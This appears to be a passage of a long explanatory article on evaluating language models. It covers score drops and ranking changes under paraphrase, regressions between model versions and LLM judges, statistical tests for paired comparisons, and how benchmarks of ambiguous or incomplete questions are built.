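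Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models' scores dropped more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and drop. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because the score of a model that is already guessing cannot fall much. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, started at 13.3% and gained 0.3 points. Among the 18 models that started above 60%, the drops ranged only from 7.6 to 10.2 points. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models' scores tended to drop less.

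### Why the studies disagree about rankings

Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (September 2025), Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing left the ranking of 34 models largely intact, though most scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 did worse, one did better and five hardly changed. Kostić and colleagues' results fall between these two, with stable rankings on MMLU and less stable ones on SQuAD and AMEGA.

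Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured stability. The 63% counts any change of order, even if two neighbouring models swap places and the rest stay put. The other two studies use Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of models change order:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in reversed order / all pairs)

Six models form 15 pairs, so τ falls to 0.87 if two models swap places in the ranking. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, and one swap lowers τ only to 0.99. Kostić and colleagues report a τ of 0.98 on MMLU after synonym changes, which means two or three pairs swapped. They call this ranking stable, but Brittlebench would count it as changed.

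Rewording is also less likely to change a ranking when the models' scores are far apart, because two models swap places only if their scores shift relative to each other by more than the original gap. The models Lunardi and colleagues tested averaged between 24% and 87%, and six of them scored no better than guessing, so many of the gaps were too wide for a paraphrase to close. In Brittlebench, Llama 3.3 70B led Llama 3.1 70B by only 1.7 points on average. All three kinds of paraphrase lowered Llama 3.3's average and raised Llama 3.1's, so the two swapped places, while the other four models kept theirs.

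The effect also depends on the kind of change. In Brittlebench, Spearman rank correlations averaged 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases but only 0.63 for line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks. For scale, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six gives 0.94. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0%, below the smaller Qwen3-4B, which fell to 68.5%. The 63% figure combines changes like these with paraphrases, whereas Lunardi and colleagues tested only paraphrases.

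Kostić and colleagues attribute the less stable rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA to the complexity of those tasks, but the smaller number of questions may explain as much. Their version of MMLU has 15,858 questions, their SQuAD sample has 1,000, and AMEGA has 135. Their example of an unstable ranking is GPT-4.1-Nano, which fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD after synonym changes. The models originally ranked eighth to twelfth were within half a point of one another on the measure that gives credit for answers close in meaning, so a different sample of 1,000 questions might have reordered them without any rewording.

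One good wording is therefore enough to choose between a strong model and a much weaker one. If two models are a point or two apart, the wording can determine which comes first, so it is better to compare them on several wordings or treat them as equal.

### Memorised wording or weak handling of language

Researchers often suspect that models have seen public benchmark questions in training. A model that memorised an answer along with the question's exact wording might fail when the wording changes. A model that never saw the question might also fail because it handles some phrasings badly. Memorisation would mean that the original score was too high, while weak handling of language would mean that users get worse answers when they phrase things in certain ways.

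*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two small models from 2024 on about 300 questions each from the easy and hard parts of ARC. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased, with the answer options unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on the easy part and from 89% to 83% on the hard part. Mistral-7B's fell from 84% to 74% on the easy part and from 75% to 69% on the hard part.

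Navarro Carranza reads the drops as a possible sign of memorisation, but weak handling of language would produce the same result. Navarro Carranza didn't check whether the questions had appeared in the models' training data. Bad paraphrases could also have contributed to the drops. The automatic checks covered length and whether the text had changed, but not meaning, and Navarro Carranza found cases where the paraphraser had added or left out information.

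Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by checking whether rewording lowered scores more on older benchmarks, whose questions have had more time to enter training data. It tended to, but the correlation was only −0.33, which is far from statistically significant with six benchmarks.

The results of Faghih and colleagues are evidence against memorisation as the main cause. They gave 13 models free-text questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, using paraphrases written by GPT-4.1-mini and approved by two automatic checks. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) answered 38.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording. Its most common result across all the wordings was correct on 38.4%, but differed from its original result on 13.9% of the questions. Gains and losses must have roughly cancelled out, and remembering the original wording can't explain why a paraphrase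 turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Some of the changes they count are harmless. They mark each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so switching from a wrong guess to declining to answer also counts as a change. Qwen3-1.7B's result changed on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions, although it got only 1.1% right in the original wording, so most of the changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

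GSM8K gives a more direct test. GPT-4.1's average accuracy across all wordings was 4.3 points lower than on the originals, but the accuracy of its most common result was only 0.4 points lower. If the model could answer many questions only in their original wording, it would have failed most paraphrases of those questions, and the most common result would also have been wrong. It seems instead to have failed on one or two paraphrases of a question and answered the rest correctly.

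Faulty paraphrases could also produce this pattern. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on GSM8K, although their original scores ranged from 63% to 95%. A small share of faulty paraphrases would lower every model's score by a similar amount. Human reviewers found that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases, depending on the benchmark, asked the same thing as the original, so this remains a possible explanation. Faghih and colleagues say that a stricter check with several judges didn't change their conclusions.

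Brittlebench also suggests that the models that lost less than a point to paraphrases weren't relying on memorised wording. Its benchmarks are all public and most are several years old, so a model that did would probably have lost more. But these models may still have seen the questions before. A model may recognise a paraphrased question and recall the answer, in which case its original and paraphrased scores would both be too high.

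A better test would use questions written after the models' training ended, each in two equally natural wordings. The models couldn't have memorised either one, so any difference in accuracy beyond chance would come from the wording. Repeating the test on old public questions would then show how much the familiar wording adds to accuracy.

### Opinions, output formats and newer models

In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions and five human-checked paraphrases of each. The models had to reply "yes", "no" or "neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B changed their answers more readily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent but disagreed with the other models more often. Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute stability more to training and reasoning design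 than to size, but the models differ in too many ways for a comparison of five to separate these causes. All five models date from early 2025 or before.

Rewording can also break the format of a model's reply without changing its decision. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result as JSON, a format that other programs can read. They worded the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times. With the first wording, 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies contained readable JSON. With another, only 31.2% did, even though the model chose the same category for 94% of the items. Results barely changed when the first wording was repeated, so chance can't explain the drop.

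Five of the eight models produced readable JSON at least 84% of the time under every wording. The other three models' failures may partly reflect a 150-token limit on replies, since a model that begins with an explanation could run out of space before finishing the JSON. A developer whose software depends on such output has reason to test several wordings of the instructions.

Published tests lag behind the models people use, and no test comparable to Brittlebench seems to have appeared for models released in the second half of 2026. The closest is a small check in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 questions about whether to attend first to a living subject or an object, and 262 remained after checks by two other models. The four models tested showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living subject first. The check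 compared averages, so individual decisions may still have changed in both directions.

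## Comparing one model version with the next

A new model version that scores higher on average can still get questions wrong that the older version got right. Each such question is a version regression. Sheng and Lu (2026) give an example in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. When they asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the reference answer, and the newer Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. A good comparison shows how many questions only the newer version got right, how many only the older version got right, and how much of this is due to chance.

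### Setting up a fair comparison

The tester gives both versions the same items in the same wordings, with the same temperature and limit on reply length, so that only the model differs. Each item needs more than one wording, because versions can react differently to a change in wording, as Llama 3.1 and 3.3 did in Brittlebench. A prompt refined on the older version may also favour that version. Testing with it still shows what happens if a company swaps the model and changes nothing else. To find out which version can do the job better, the tester should also try a prompt written for the newer one.

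The scorer must also stay the same, which means an LLM judge's version can't change. The safest method is to save the older model version's replies and have one judge score both sets together, instead of comparing new scores with old ones.

Reasoning settings can matter as much as the version. Sheng and Lu switched Qwen3's reasoning off so that both versions answered directly. This makes the comparison cleaner but less useful to someone who will use Qwen3 with reasoning on. The same "low" setting may also produce different amounts of reasoning in two versions, so it helps to record how many tokens each reply used.

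The tester then records exactly which models ran. A name such as "GPT-5 mini" is too vague, because a provider can change the model behind it. Many providers offer dated snapshots, and open models have revision codes that identify the exact files. For an open model, the record should also include the software, hardware and any compression.

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 benchmark items twice with the same command, and 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing the software, the type of processor or the number of processors flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. None of these changes significantly lowered accuracy, but a tester who compared single runs could have mistaken the flips for the effect of an update.

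Both versions need repeated runs because a single model's verdicts can change from one run to the next. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed items on one run and 8 on the next. Only 11 verdicts stayed the same, with four changing from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If the second run had come from a new version, the tester would have recorded those four as regressions. This was the least stable of the eight groups of items in that retest, and in most of the others nearly every verdict stayed the same.

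The tester should also keep some wordings unpublished, because a later version may have trained on anything that was public. If the newer version gains ten points on the published wordings and two on the unpublished ones, a likely reason is that it saw the published ones in training. The tester should keep some whole items private as well, because a model may still recall a memorised answer when the question is reworded.

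Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the research proposals in their test, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. This shows that two versions can differ in how familiar they are with the same test, but it doesn't prove that the newer version trained on the proposals.

### Why the net gain is not enough

Once the results are paired, every item falls into one of four groups. The table shows two invented updates that both raise accuracy from 80% to 85% on 1,000 items.

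| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 790 | 700 |
| Gained (wrong, then right) | 60 | 150 |
| Lost (right, then wrong) | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong in both versions | 140 | 50 |
| Share of the older version's right answers lost | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| McNemar's statistic | 35.7 | 10.0 |

McNemar's test checks whether the split between gains and losses is too uneven to be chance. It ignores the items on which the two versions agree:

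McNemar's statistic = (gains − losses)² / (gains + losses)

The statistic is 50²/70, or about 35.7, for update A and 50²/250, or 10, for update B. If the versions were equally accurate, it would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so both gains are very unlikely to be chance. The evidence for update B is weaker because the same net gain of 50 items comes from many more changes. When fewer than about 25 items have changed, it is better to use an exact version of the test, which treats each changed item as a coin toss. With nine losses and three gains, for example, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

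Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If the tester treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of items, the five-point gain would have a standard error of 1.7 points for either update. With pairing, the standard error is 0.8 points for update A and 1.6 for update B.

McNemar's test only shows whether average accuracy has changed, so the statistic is zero when equal numbers of answers become right and wrong, however many there are. Users who depend on a question that the old version answered correctly would notice that the same wording now gets a wrong answer. They may never notice the newly correct answers, because people tend to stop asking questions that a model gets wrong.

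Suppose a user has ten routine questions that the older version answered correctly, and each is as likely to be lost as the items in the test. If the losses are independent, the user has about a 12% chance of getting at least one wrong answer after update A and a 74% chance after update B. The tester should read the lost items as well as count them, since ten losses about drug doses could matter more than 100 about film trivia.

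Some losses would have happened without an update. If 30 right answers turn wrong between two runs of the older version, only about 70 of update B's 100 losses are due to the update. The number of flips alone doesn't show whether a model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed forms of Llama-3.1-8B that flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of the results. Gains and losses cancelled out in the first, but accuracy fell by 0.79 points in the second, and a drop that large would happen by chance about 2 times in 100,000.

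McNemar's test needs one result per item from each version. With the design suggested earlier, of 300 items, five wordings and two runs, each version gives ten related answers per item. Treating all 3,000 answers as separate items would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The tester should instead calculate the share of right answers that each version gives on each item, and take the difference dᵢ:

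Standard error of the change = standard deviation of dᵢ / √n

If the differences between the two versions' scores on each item have a standard deviation of 30 points across 300 items, the standard error of the average difference is 1.7 points. For scores like these, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two versions' scores on each item, repeats this many times, and counts how often a change at least as large as the observed one appears.

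After real updates, models fail some tasks that the previous version solved. Sheng and Lu studied six updates of small open models released between 2023 and 2025, which raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points. In the five updates they analysed most closely, the older versions solved between 43 and 125 of the HumanEval programming tasks they included, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Each version attempted each task only once, so some of these losses may be due to chance.

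Low confidence from the older version predicted which multiple-choice items would be lost fairly well, but on HumanEval it was little better than guessing. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the older version. This brought a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe, because using the older version also loses some of the newer version's improvements.

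### When the updated model is a judge

Two studies from October 2026 compare successive versions of LLMs used as judges and show how much an evaluation can change when its judge is updated. They don't test chat assistants, so they can't show how often an update gives a chat user a worse answer.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had 23 model versions grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. They compared the grades with human grades from two collections, dated 2019 and 2020. With one prompt, UMBRELA, the model gives the grade directly. With the other, EXAM, the model rates how well the passage answers a list of questions, and those ratings determine the grade. The table shows some results for UMBRELA. Its last column is the regressions divided by the older version's accuracy.

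| Update | Change in accuracy, 2019 and 2020 (points) | Version regressions (share of all pairs) | Share of the older version's right grades lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | −20.2 and −21.6 | 28.0% | About 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | −15.4 and −10.7 | 22.6% | About 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +13.0 and +16.9 | 6.7% | About 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | +7.3 and +3.1 | 5.7% | About 11% |
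| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | +4.9 and +9.1 | 4.8% | About 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | +1.6 and −0.4 | 2.3% | About 5% |

The 28.0% must be a share of all pairs, although the paper describes it as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades. GPT-4o Mini graded about 58% of the pairs correctly, and losing 28% of those would lower accuracy by only 16 points, not 21. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded nearly half of the pairs that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

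With EXAM, the same update caused regressions on only 11.5% of pairs, and accuracy rose by 6.1 points on the 2019 collection and 1.0 on the 2020 one. GPT-5 Mini was therefore a worse judge than GPT-4o Mini with UMBRELA but a slightly better one with EXAM. Even with EXAM, it misgraded about a quarter of the pairs that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. The researchers suggest that EXAM's list of questions keeps a judge's grades more consistent during a large update. But when they moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, EXAM produced more regressions than UMBRELA (11.5% compared with 4.8%), so neither prompt always leads to fewer regressions.

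A regression here can mean that grades differ by only one point. On the 2020 collection, the correlation between UMBRELA's grades and human grades hardly changed between the two GPT versions (0.550 and 0.544), but exact agreement fell from 60% to 39%. GPT-5 Mini may have used the scale differently without becoming much worse at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. This would still disrupt any system with a fixed cut-off, such as one that keeps every passage graded 2 or higher.

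Chance could also explain part of the smallest regression rates. The researchers ran each Gemini Flash version three times and found that total accuracy hardly changed between runs, but they don't report how many individual grades changed.

Zhang and Yang took more care to separate the effects of an update from chance. They had successive versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals, then had each version score them again. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 different proposals. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, and the software read every score correctly, so the problem was in how the model chose scores. When version 3.2 replaced 3.1, 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% changed, but this was only 14 percentage points more than the turnover between repeated runs of the same version.

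The researchers then paraphrased the scoring instructions and tried both versions on 48 proposals. The table shows the results at the temperature used in the main test. "Separation" is the gap between the scores of sound and flawed proposals, in standard deviations.

| Version and instructions | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Share given the most common score | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
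| Mistral-Small 3.1, original | 0.94 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1, paraphrase | 0.87 | 60% | 1.17 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2, original | 0.31 | 90% | 0.24 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2, paraphrase | 0.53 | 65% | 0.92 |

The paraphrase partly fixed the newer version's scoring and barely changed the spread of the older version's scores. The older version's other two figures did change, so the wording had some effect on it too. One paraphrase can't show how common such differences are, but a tester who had used only the original instructions would have overestimated the gap between the versions.

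Newer judges weren't consistently stricter or more lenient either. Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 gave lower ones than GPT-5.4. Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new judge with about 200 calls on examples of known quality. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient than the old one, the tester can adjust the scores. If it ranks the examples in a different order, the tester needs to score everything again or keep the old judge. The tester shouldn't use a judge that gives nearly everything the same score.

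### ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025

Comparisons between versions of well-known products often involve other differences besides the version. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from business research articles and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They asked about each hypothesis ten times in identical words in mid-2024, repeated the test in mid-2025, and compared the answers with the articles' findings.

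| | 2024 (GPT-3.5) | 2025 (GPT-5 mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| All ten answers right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All ten answers wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right and some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Accuracy on hypotheses the research did not support | 13.6% | 16.4% |

Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports that ChatGPT gave the right answer all ten times for 73% of the hypotheses. It gave ten identical answers for 86.8%, which includes the 13.9% it got wrong every time. The wording never changed, so the test measures variation between repeated runs, not sensitivity to wording.

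The accuracy figures are weak evidence of skill. ChatGPT was right on only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses in 2025, so it could reach 80% overall only if at least about 76% of the hypotheses were supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored about 76% or more, roughly the same as GPT-3.5. Cicek and colleagues calculated their adjusted accuracy of 60% by assuming that guessing would be right half the time, which overstates ChatGPT's skill.

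GPT-5 mini is also a smaller member of a later generation and can reason before answering, while GPT-3.5 was a general model without that step. Any of these differences could explain the improvement, and comparing GPT-3.5 with the full GPT-5 might have given a different result. The paper gives no snapshot identifiers or reasoning settings. According to the university, the researchers used the free version of ChatGPT both times, so the study reasonably compares what non-paying users received in the two years. It is weak evidence, however, for the paper's broader claim that AI reasoning improved only marginally.

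Cicek and colleagues paired ChatGPT's 2024 and 2025 results for each hypothesis. The gain was statistically significant, and the scores for individual hypotheses had a correlation of 0.77 between the two years. But the paper doesn't report how many hypotheses ChatGPT got right in 2024 and wrong in 2025, so the number of version regressions is unknown.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

A model's preference for one answer also caused confusion in 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse. In the first edition of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

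Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When they tried 500 numbers that weren't prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that the original test gave no evidence of a loss of capability.

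Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of numbers may explain part of the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while the revised test included easy cases such as even numbers, which the March version could often recognise as not prime.

Much of the remaining drop came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. The researchers told it to think step by step. The March version's replies averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged four, just enough for a yes or no. Without that instruction, the gap between the versions was 9 points instead of 33.

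Such a change can hurt users even if the model could still do the task with another prompt. In an October 2023 summary of the dispute, Narayanan and Kapoor said that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability. The June version also added text around its code, which people could ignore but which could break a program that ran the reply directly. Developers could postpone the problem by using a dated snapshot, but OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months, so developers still had to test the newer version before the old one was withdrawn.

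## Building a test of ambiguous questions

The tests described so far give each item one right answer. A test of ambiguous questions needs several right answers for some items and one for the rest, and the tester has to know which items are ambiguous before testing any model. Most of the work is finding readings that aren't apparent from the question alone.

### From a question to a test item

The tester first collects questions, preferably from real users, because invented questions may contain only the kinds of ambiguity their writer thought of. Someone then looks up the subject of each question, lists the reasonable readings, and rewrites the question once for each reading, adding just enough to rule out the others.

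| Part of the test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | Depends on the reading |
| Disambiguated version | When did the first Harry Potter film premiere in London? | 4 November 2001 |
| Disambiguated version | When did the first Harry Potter film come out in cinemas across Britain? | 16 November 2001 |
| Clear question, as a control | Who directed the first Harry Potter film? | Chris Columbus |

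*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for disambiguated versions of a question. Each version must have only one answer, which rules out "When did the first Harry Potter film come out in 2001?" That answer must also be a reasonable answer to the original question, which rules out asking about the second film. Versions with the same answer count as one reading, as with "premiere in London" and "premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square".

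A test of ambiguous questions also needs clear questions as controls, because otherwise a model that always asks for clarification would get a perfect score. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of missing information with 200 ambiguous questions each and 800 clear ones. Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, scored about 21% on each kind when told to either answer or ask a clarifying question, close to the 20% it would have scored by always asking.

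Disambiguated versions make good controls because they are on the same subject as the ambiguous questions. But they are usually longer, and a model could learn to treat short questions as ambiguous, so the test also needs clear short questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used both kinds of control. When asked whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4o correctly classified 80% of the ambiguous ones but only 38% of the clear ones. Without controls, it would have looked good at spotting ambiguity.

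### AmbigQA

Su and Cardie, Tang and colleagues, and CLAMBER all use questions from AmbigQA, which Min and colleagues built from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. They gave paid annotators a search box limited to English Wikipedia and asked them to find every plausible answer. Annotators who found more than one answer wrote a minimally changed version of the question for each.

For the questions meant for testing models, two annotators worked separately, and a third checked and combined their answers unless the two lists matched exactly. The third annotator changed something on 24% of the questions. To measure agreement between two lists of answers, Min and colleagues used F1:

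F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of one list's answers that also appear in the other, and recall is the same share with the lists swapped. If one annotator gives both Harry Potter dates and the other gives only 16 November, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The average F1 between the first two annotators was 0.61, so people working alone often missed readings or added doubtful ones. On 50 checked questions, the researchers' own answers matched the final ones more closely, with an F1 of 0.89.

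More than half of the development and test questions had several answers, partly because people search before they know the answer, so they can't tell which distinctions matter. Someone who asks in which season Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy* may not know that they marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. The share also depends on how hard annotators look for multiple answers. It was 47% in the training set, where one person worked on each question and nobody checked the result.

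Some of these questions are ambiguous only under a broad definition. Tang and colleagues don't consider "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" or "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" ambiguous. The annotators had split the first into its two parts and added a reading about the first woman to the second. Tang and colleagues also found missing readings and wrong answers. They didn't estimate how common these errors are, so the true share of ambiguous questions could be higher or lower than half. Their corrected set, AmbigQA-HQ, has only 100 questions, 96 of them from the original.

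AmbigQA's questions about recent events are now the most outdated. For "When does the new Family Guy season come out?", the annotators gave dates for up to three of the latest seasons before 1 January 2018, so the accepted answers range from 2015 to 2017. A model that gives the date of the newest season today helps the user but is marked wrong. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, 13 depended on time in this way. A question that was clear in 2018 may also have become ambiguous since, for example because of a remake. Anyone reusing the questions should remove or update those that depend on the date. The answers have also been public since 2020, so current models have probably seen many of them in training.

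### Kinds of ambiguity

Su and Cardie sorted AmbigQA's ambiguous questions into six kinds, plus "other". The table uses their examples, and its last column gives the closest of CLAMBER's eight categories for each kind.

| Kind | Example | What is left open | Closest in CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Who was the president? | The year | When |
| Identity | Who is Ben Stone? | Which of several characters with that name | Lexical |
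| Version | Who played Annie? | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 film | What |
| Scope | Where did fighting happen in WWI? | A continent, a front or a single battle | What |
| Meaning | What is the flower of the dead in Spanish? | A literal translation or the cultural symbol | Lexical |
| Place | When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018? | The American or British broadcast | Where |

CLAMBER covers more than questions with several factual answers. Its "whom" category contains requests that lack personal details, such as a request for gift ideas for the user's mother. The "semantic" category includes pronouns that could refer to anyone, as in "When did he land on the moon?" "Contradiction" contains instructions whose examples fit more than one rule, and "unfamiliar" contains questions about things the model can't know, including invented species.

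These extra categories call for different responses. A question about an invented species has no second reading, so a model should say that it doesn't recognise the name. A model can answer a request for gift ideas with a useful list straight away. CLAMBER also treats "Give me the steps to purchase a new pair of shoes" as ambiguous because it doesn't say whether to buy online or in a shop, but a short answer could cover both. Su and Cardie's scheme is better for factual questions, while CLAMBER's is closer to the range of things people ask an assistant. Testers who use CLAMBER should report each category separately, because an average would mix different skills.

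Reporting results by kind of ambiguity can also show which kinds models overlook. Su and Cardie compared the reasons models and people gave for calling a question ambiguous, and found that models cited shared names more often than people did and scope much less often.

### Removing a needed fact

A tester can also start with a complete problem and remove a fact needed to solve it. For example, the complete problem might be "Pens cost 2 dollars each. The shop opened 9 years ago. Mia buys 4 pens. How much does she pay?" Removing the first sentence makes the problem unsolvable, but removing the second leaves the answer at 8 dollars, so the tester has to check that the removed fact was necessary.

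*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) uses a simple version of this method. Software takes a problem and deletes a random sentence that contains a number. A language model then judges whether the problem is still solvable. If it isn't, it goes into the set of incomplete problems.

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the fact more carefully. A language model first solves the complete problem and draws a graph of which facts lead to which steps. In the pen problem, the total depends on the price and the number of pens, but not on the shop's age. The software picks a fact that the solution needs, removes or blurs it, and rewrites the problem so that the gap isn't obvious. A language model then checks that the new problem has no single answer.

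Human experts labelled 556 of these problems to test the automatic check. It was right on 93% of them, but about one in eighteen of the problems it accepted as unsolvable could still be solved. Such errors may be tolerable in training data, but in a test they would penalise models for correct answers. People therefore verified all 274 problems in Tong and colleagues' benchmark.

Ordinary maths tests can miss this weakness. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for solving complete problems, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84% to 94%, but its score on the incomplete problems fell from 22.8 to 8.7. A model trained only on solvable problems may well learn to give a number every time.

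*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) applies the method to language puzzles, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. The tester uses a formula that doesn't depend on any model to find an example the intended solution needs, then removes that example. The three models tested almost never declined to answer, even though they had been told to decline when the information was insufficient. But their accuracy fell only slightly, so they may sometimes have found the answer another way.

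Unlike a naturally ambiguous question, the pen problem without its price has no short list of readings, because the price could be anything. A model can notice the missing price by trying to solve the problem, but it needs to know about a film to notice that the film had both a premiere and a general release. People are also more likely to agree on whether a problem is solvable than on whether a question is ambiguous. But real users seldom write school problems with one sentence missing, so a good score on incomplete problems doesn't show that a model will notice the ambiguities in AmbigQA.

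### A right answer for every reading

Financial questions can combine the two designs, because users leave out facts that have only a few possible values. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) tested models on Indian mutual funds, where a program can calculate the answer to each reading from public records and tax law. Their main example is "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" Each fund comes in a Direct plan and a Regular plan, which hold the same investments but charge different fees.

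| Reading | Annual return |
|---|---|
| Regular plan, three years | 13.97% |
| Direct plan, three years | 14.72% |
| Regular plan with regular payouts, three years | 15.12% |
| Direct plan, 5,000 rupees invested every month for five years | 13.66% |
| Direct plan, one lump sum invested for five years | 15.67% |

All five figures are correct, so any of them would pass a check that only looks for the figure in the records. Yadav and colleagues list 14 details that a financial question can leave open, such as the plan, the period and the investor's tax status. They count a detail only if changing it moves the answer by more than a set tolerance. If the assistant knows the user's situation, it should answer for that situation. Otherwise it should say which reading it has used and name the important alternatives. It should ask for clarification only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline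 when the data can't provide one.

One experiment tested eleven current models on records for ten funds. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read every answer and recorded its main figure, the plan and type of investment it named, and any question it asked or alternatives it mentioned. A program then compared these details with the calculated answers. An answer such as "14.72% for the Direct plan" states which plan the figure is for, unlike "14.72%" alone. Yadav and colleagues scored the plan by the name given in the answer, because the two plans' returns can be too close to tell apart by the figure alone.

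When the question left the plan or type of investment open, 149 of 713 answers gave a figure without stating which plan or type it was for. Five of the eleven models produced 140 of these. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol produced none, but these two models also judged the answers, and the 713 include only those on which both agreed. If every disagreement counted as a failure, their own failure rates could be as high as 10% and 30%, respectively, when they fetched the data with tools.

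The order of the table's columns also affected which plan the answers gave first. Of 145 answers that gave both plans, 130 began with the plan in the first column. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 pairs of answers. The researchers didn't test whether readers pay more attention to the first figure.

Another experiment gave three older or smaller models a single figure with a vague label. One question asked how much new money had gone into equity funds, but the record contained only "growth: 84955", which was the change in the funds' total value in units of 10 million rupees. GPT-4.1 reported this figure as new money, overstating the true amount by a factor of 2.9. On questions where the figure wasn't the one requested, the three models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126, compared with 7 when they had all the candidate figures with clear labels. With the vague labels,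 GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers out of 126 and usually pointed out the problem or asked about it, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 99 wrong answers.

The last experiment concerned facts about the investor. In one case, an investor living outside India wanted to know how much a sale would pay. Tax reduces the payment to 536,350 rupees, and ignoring it overstates the amount by about 16,500. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the deciding fact in 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description only mentioned it, and in all 10 when the software required the lookup. With a checklist, GPT-4.1 looked up the fact in all 10 runs but never gave the correct amount. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up what they needed unprompted and were right in all 20 runs. The researchers had chosen Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 because both models had failed in earlier trials, so these results show how such errors arise but not how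 common they are.

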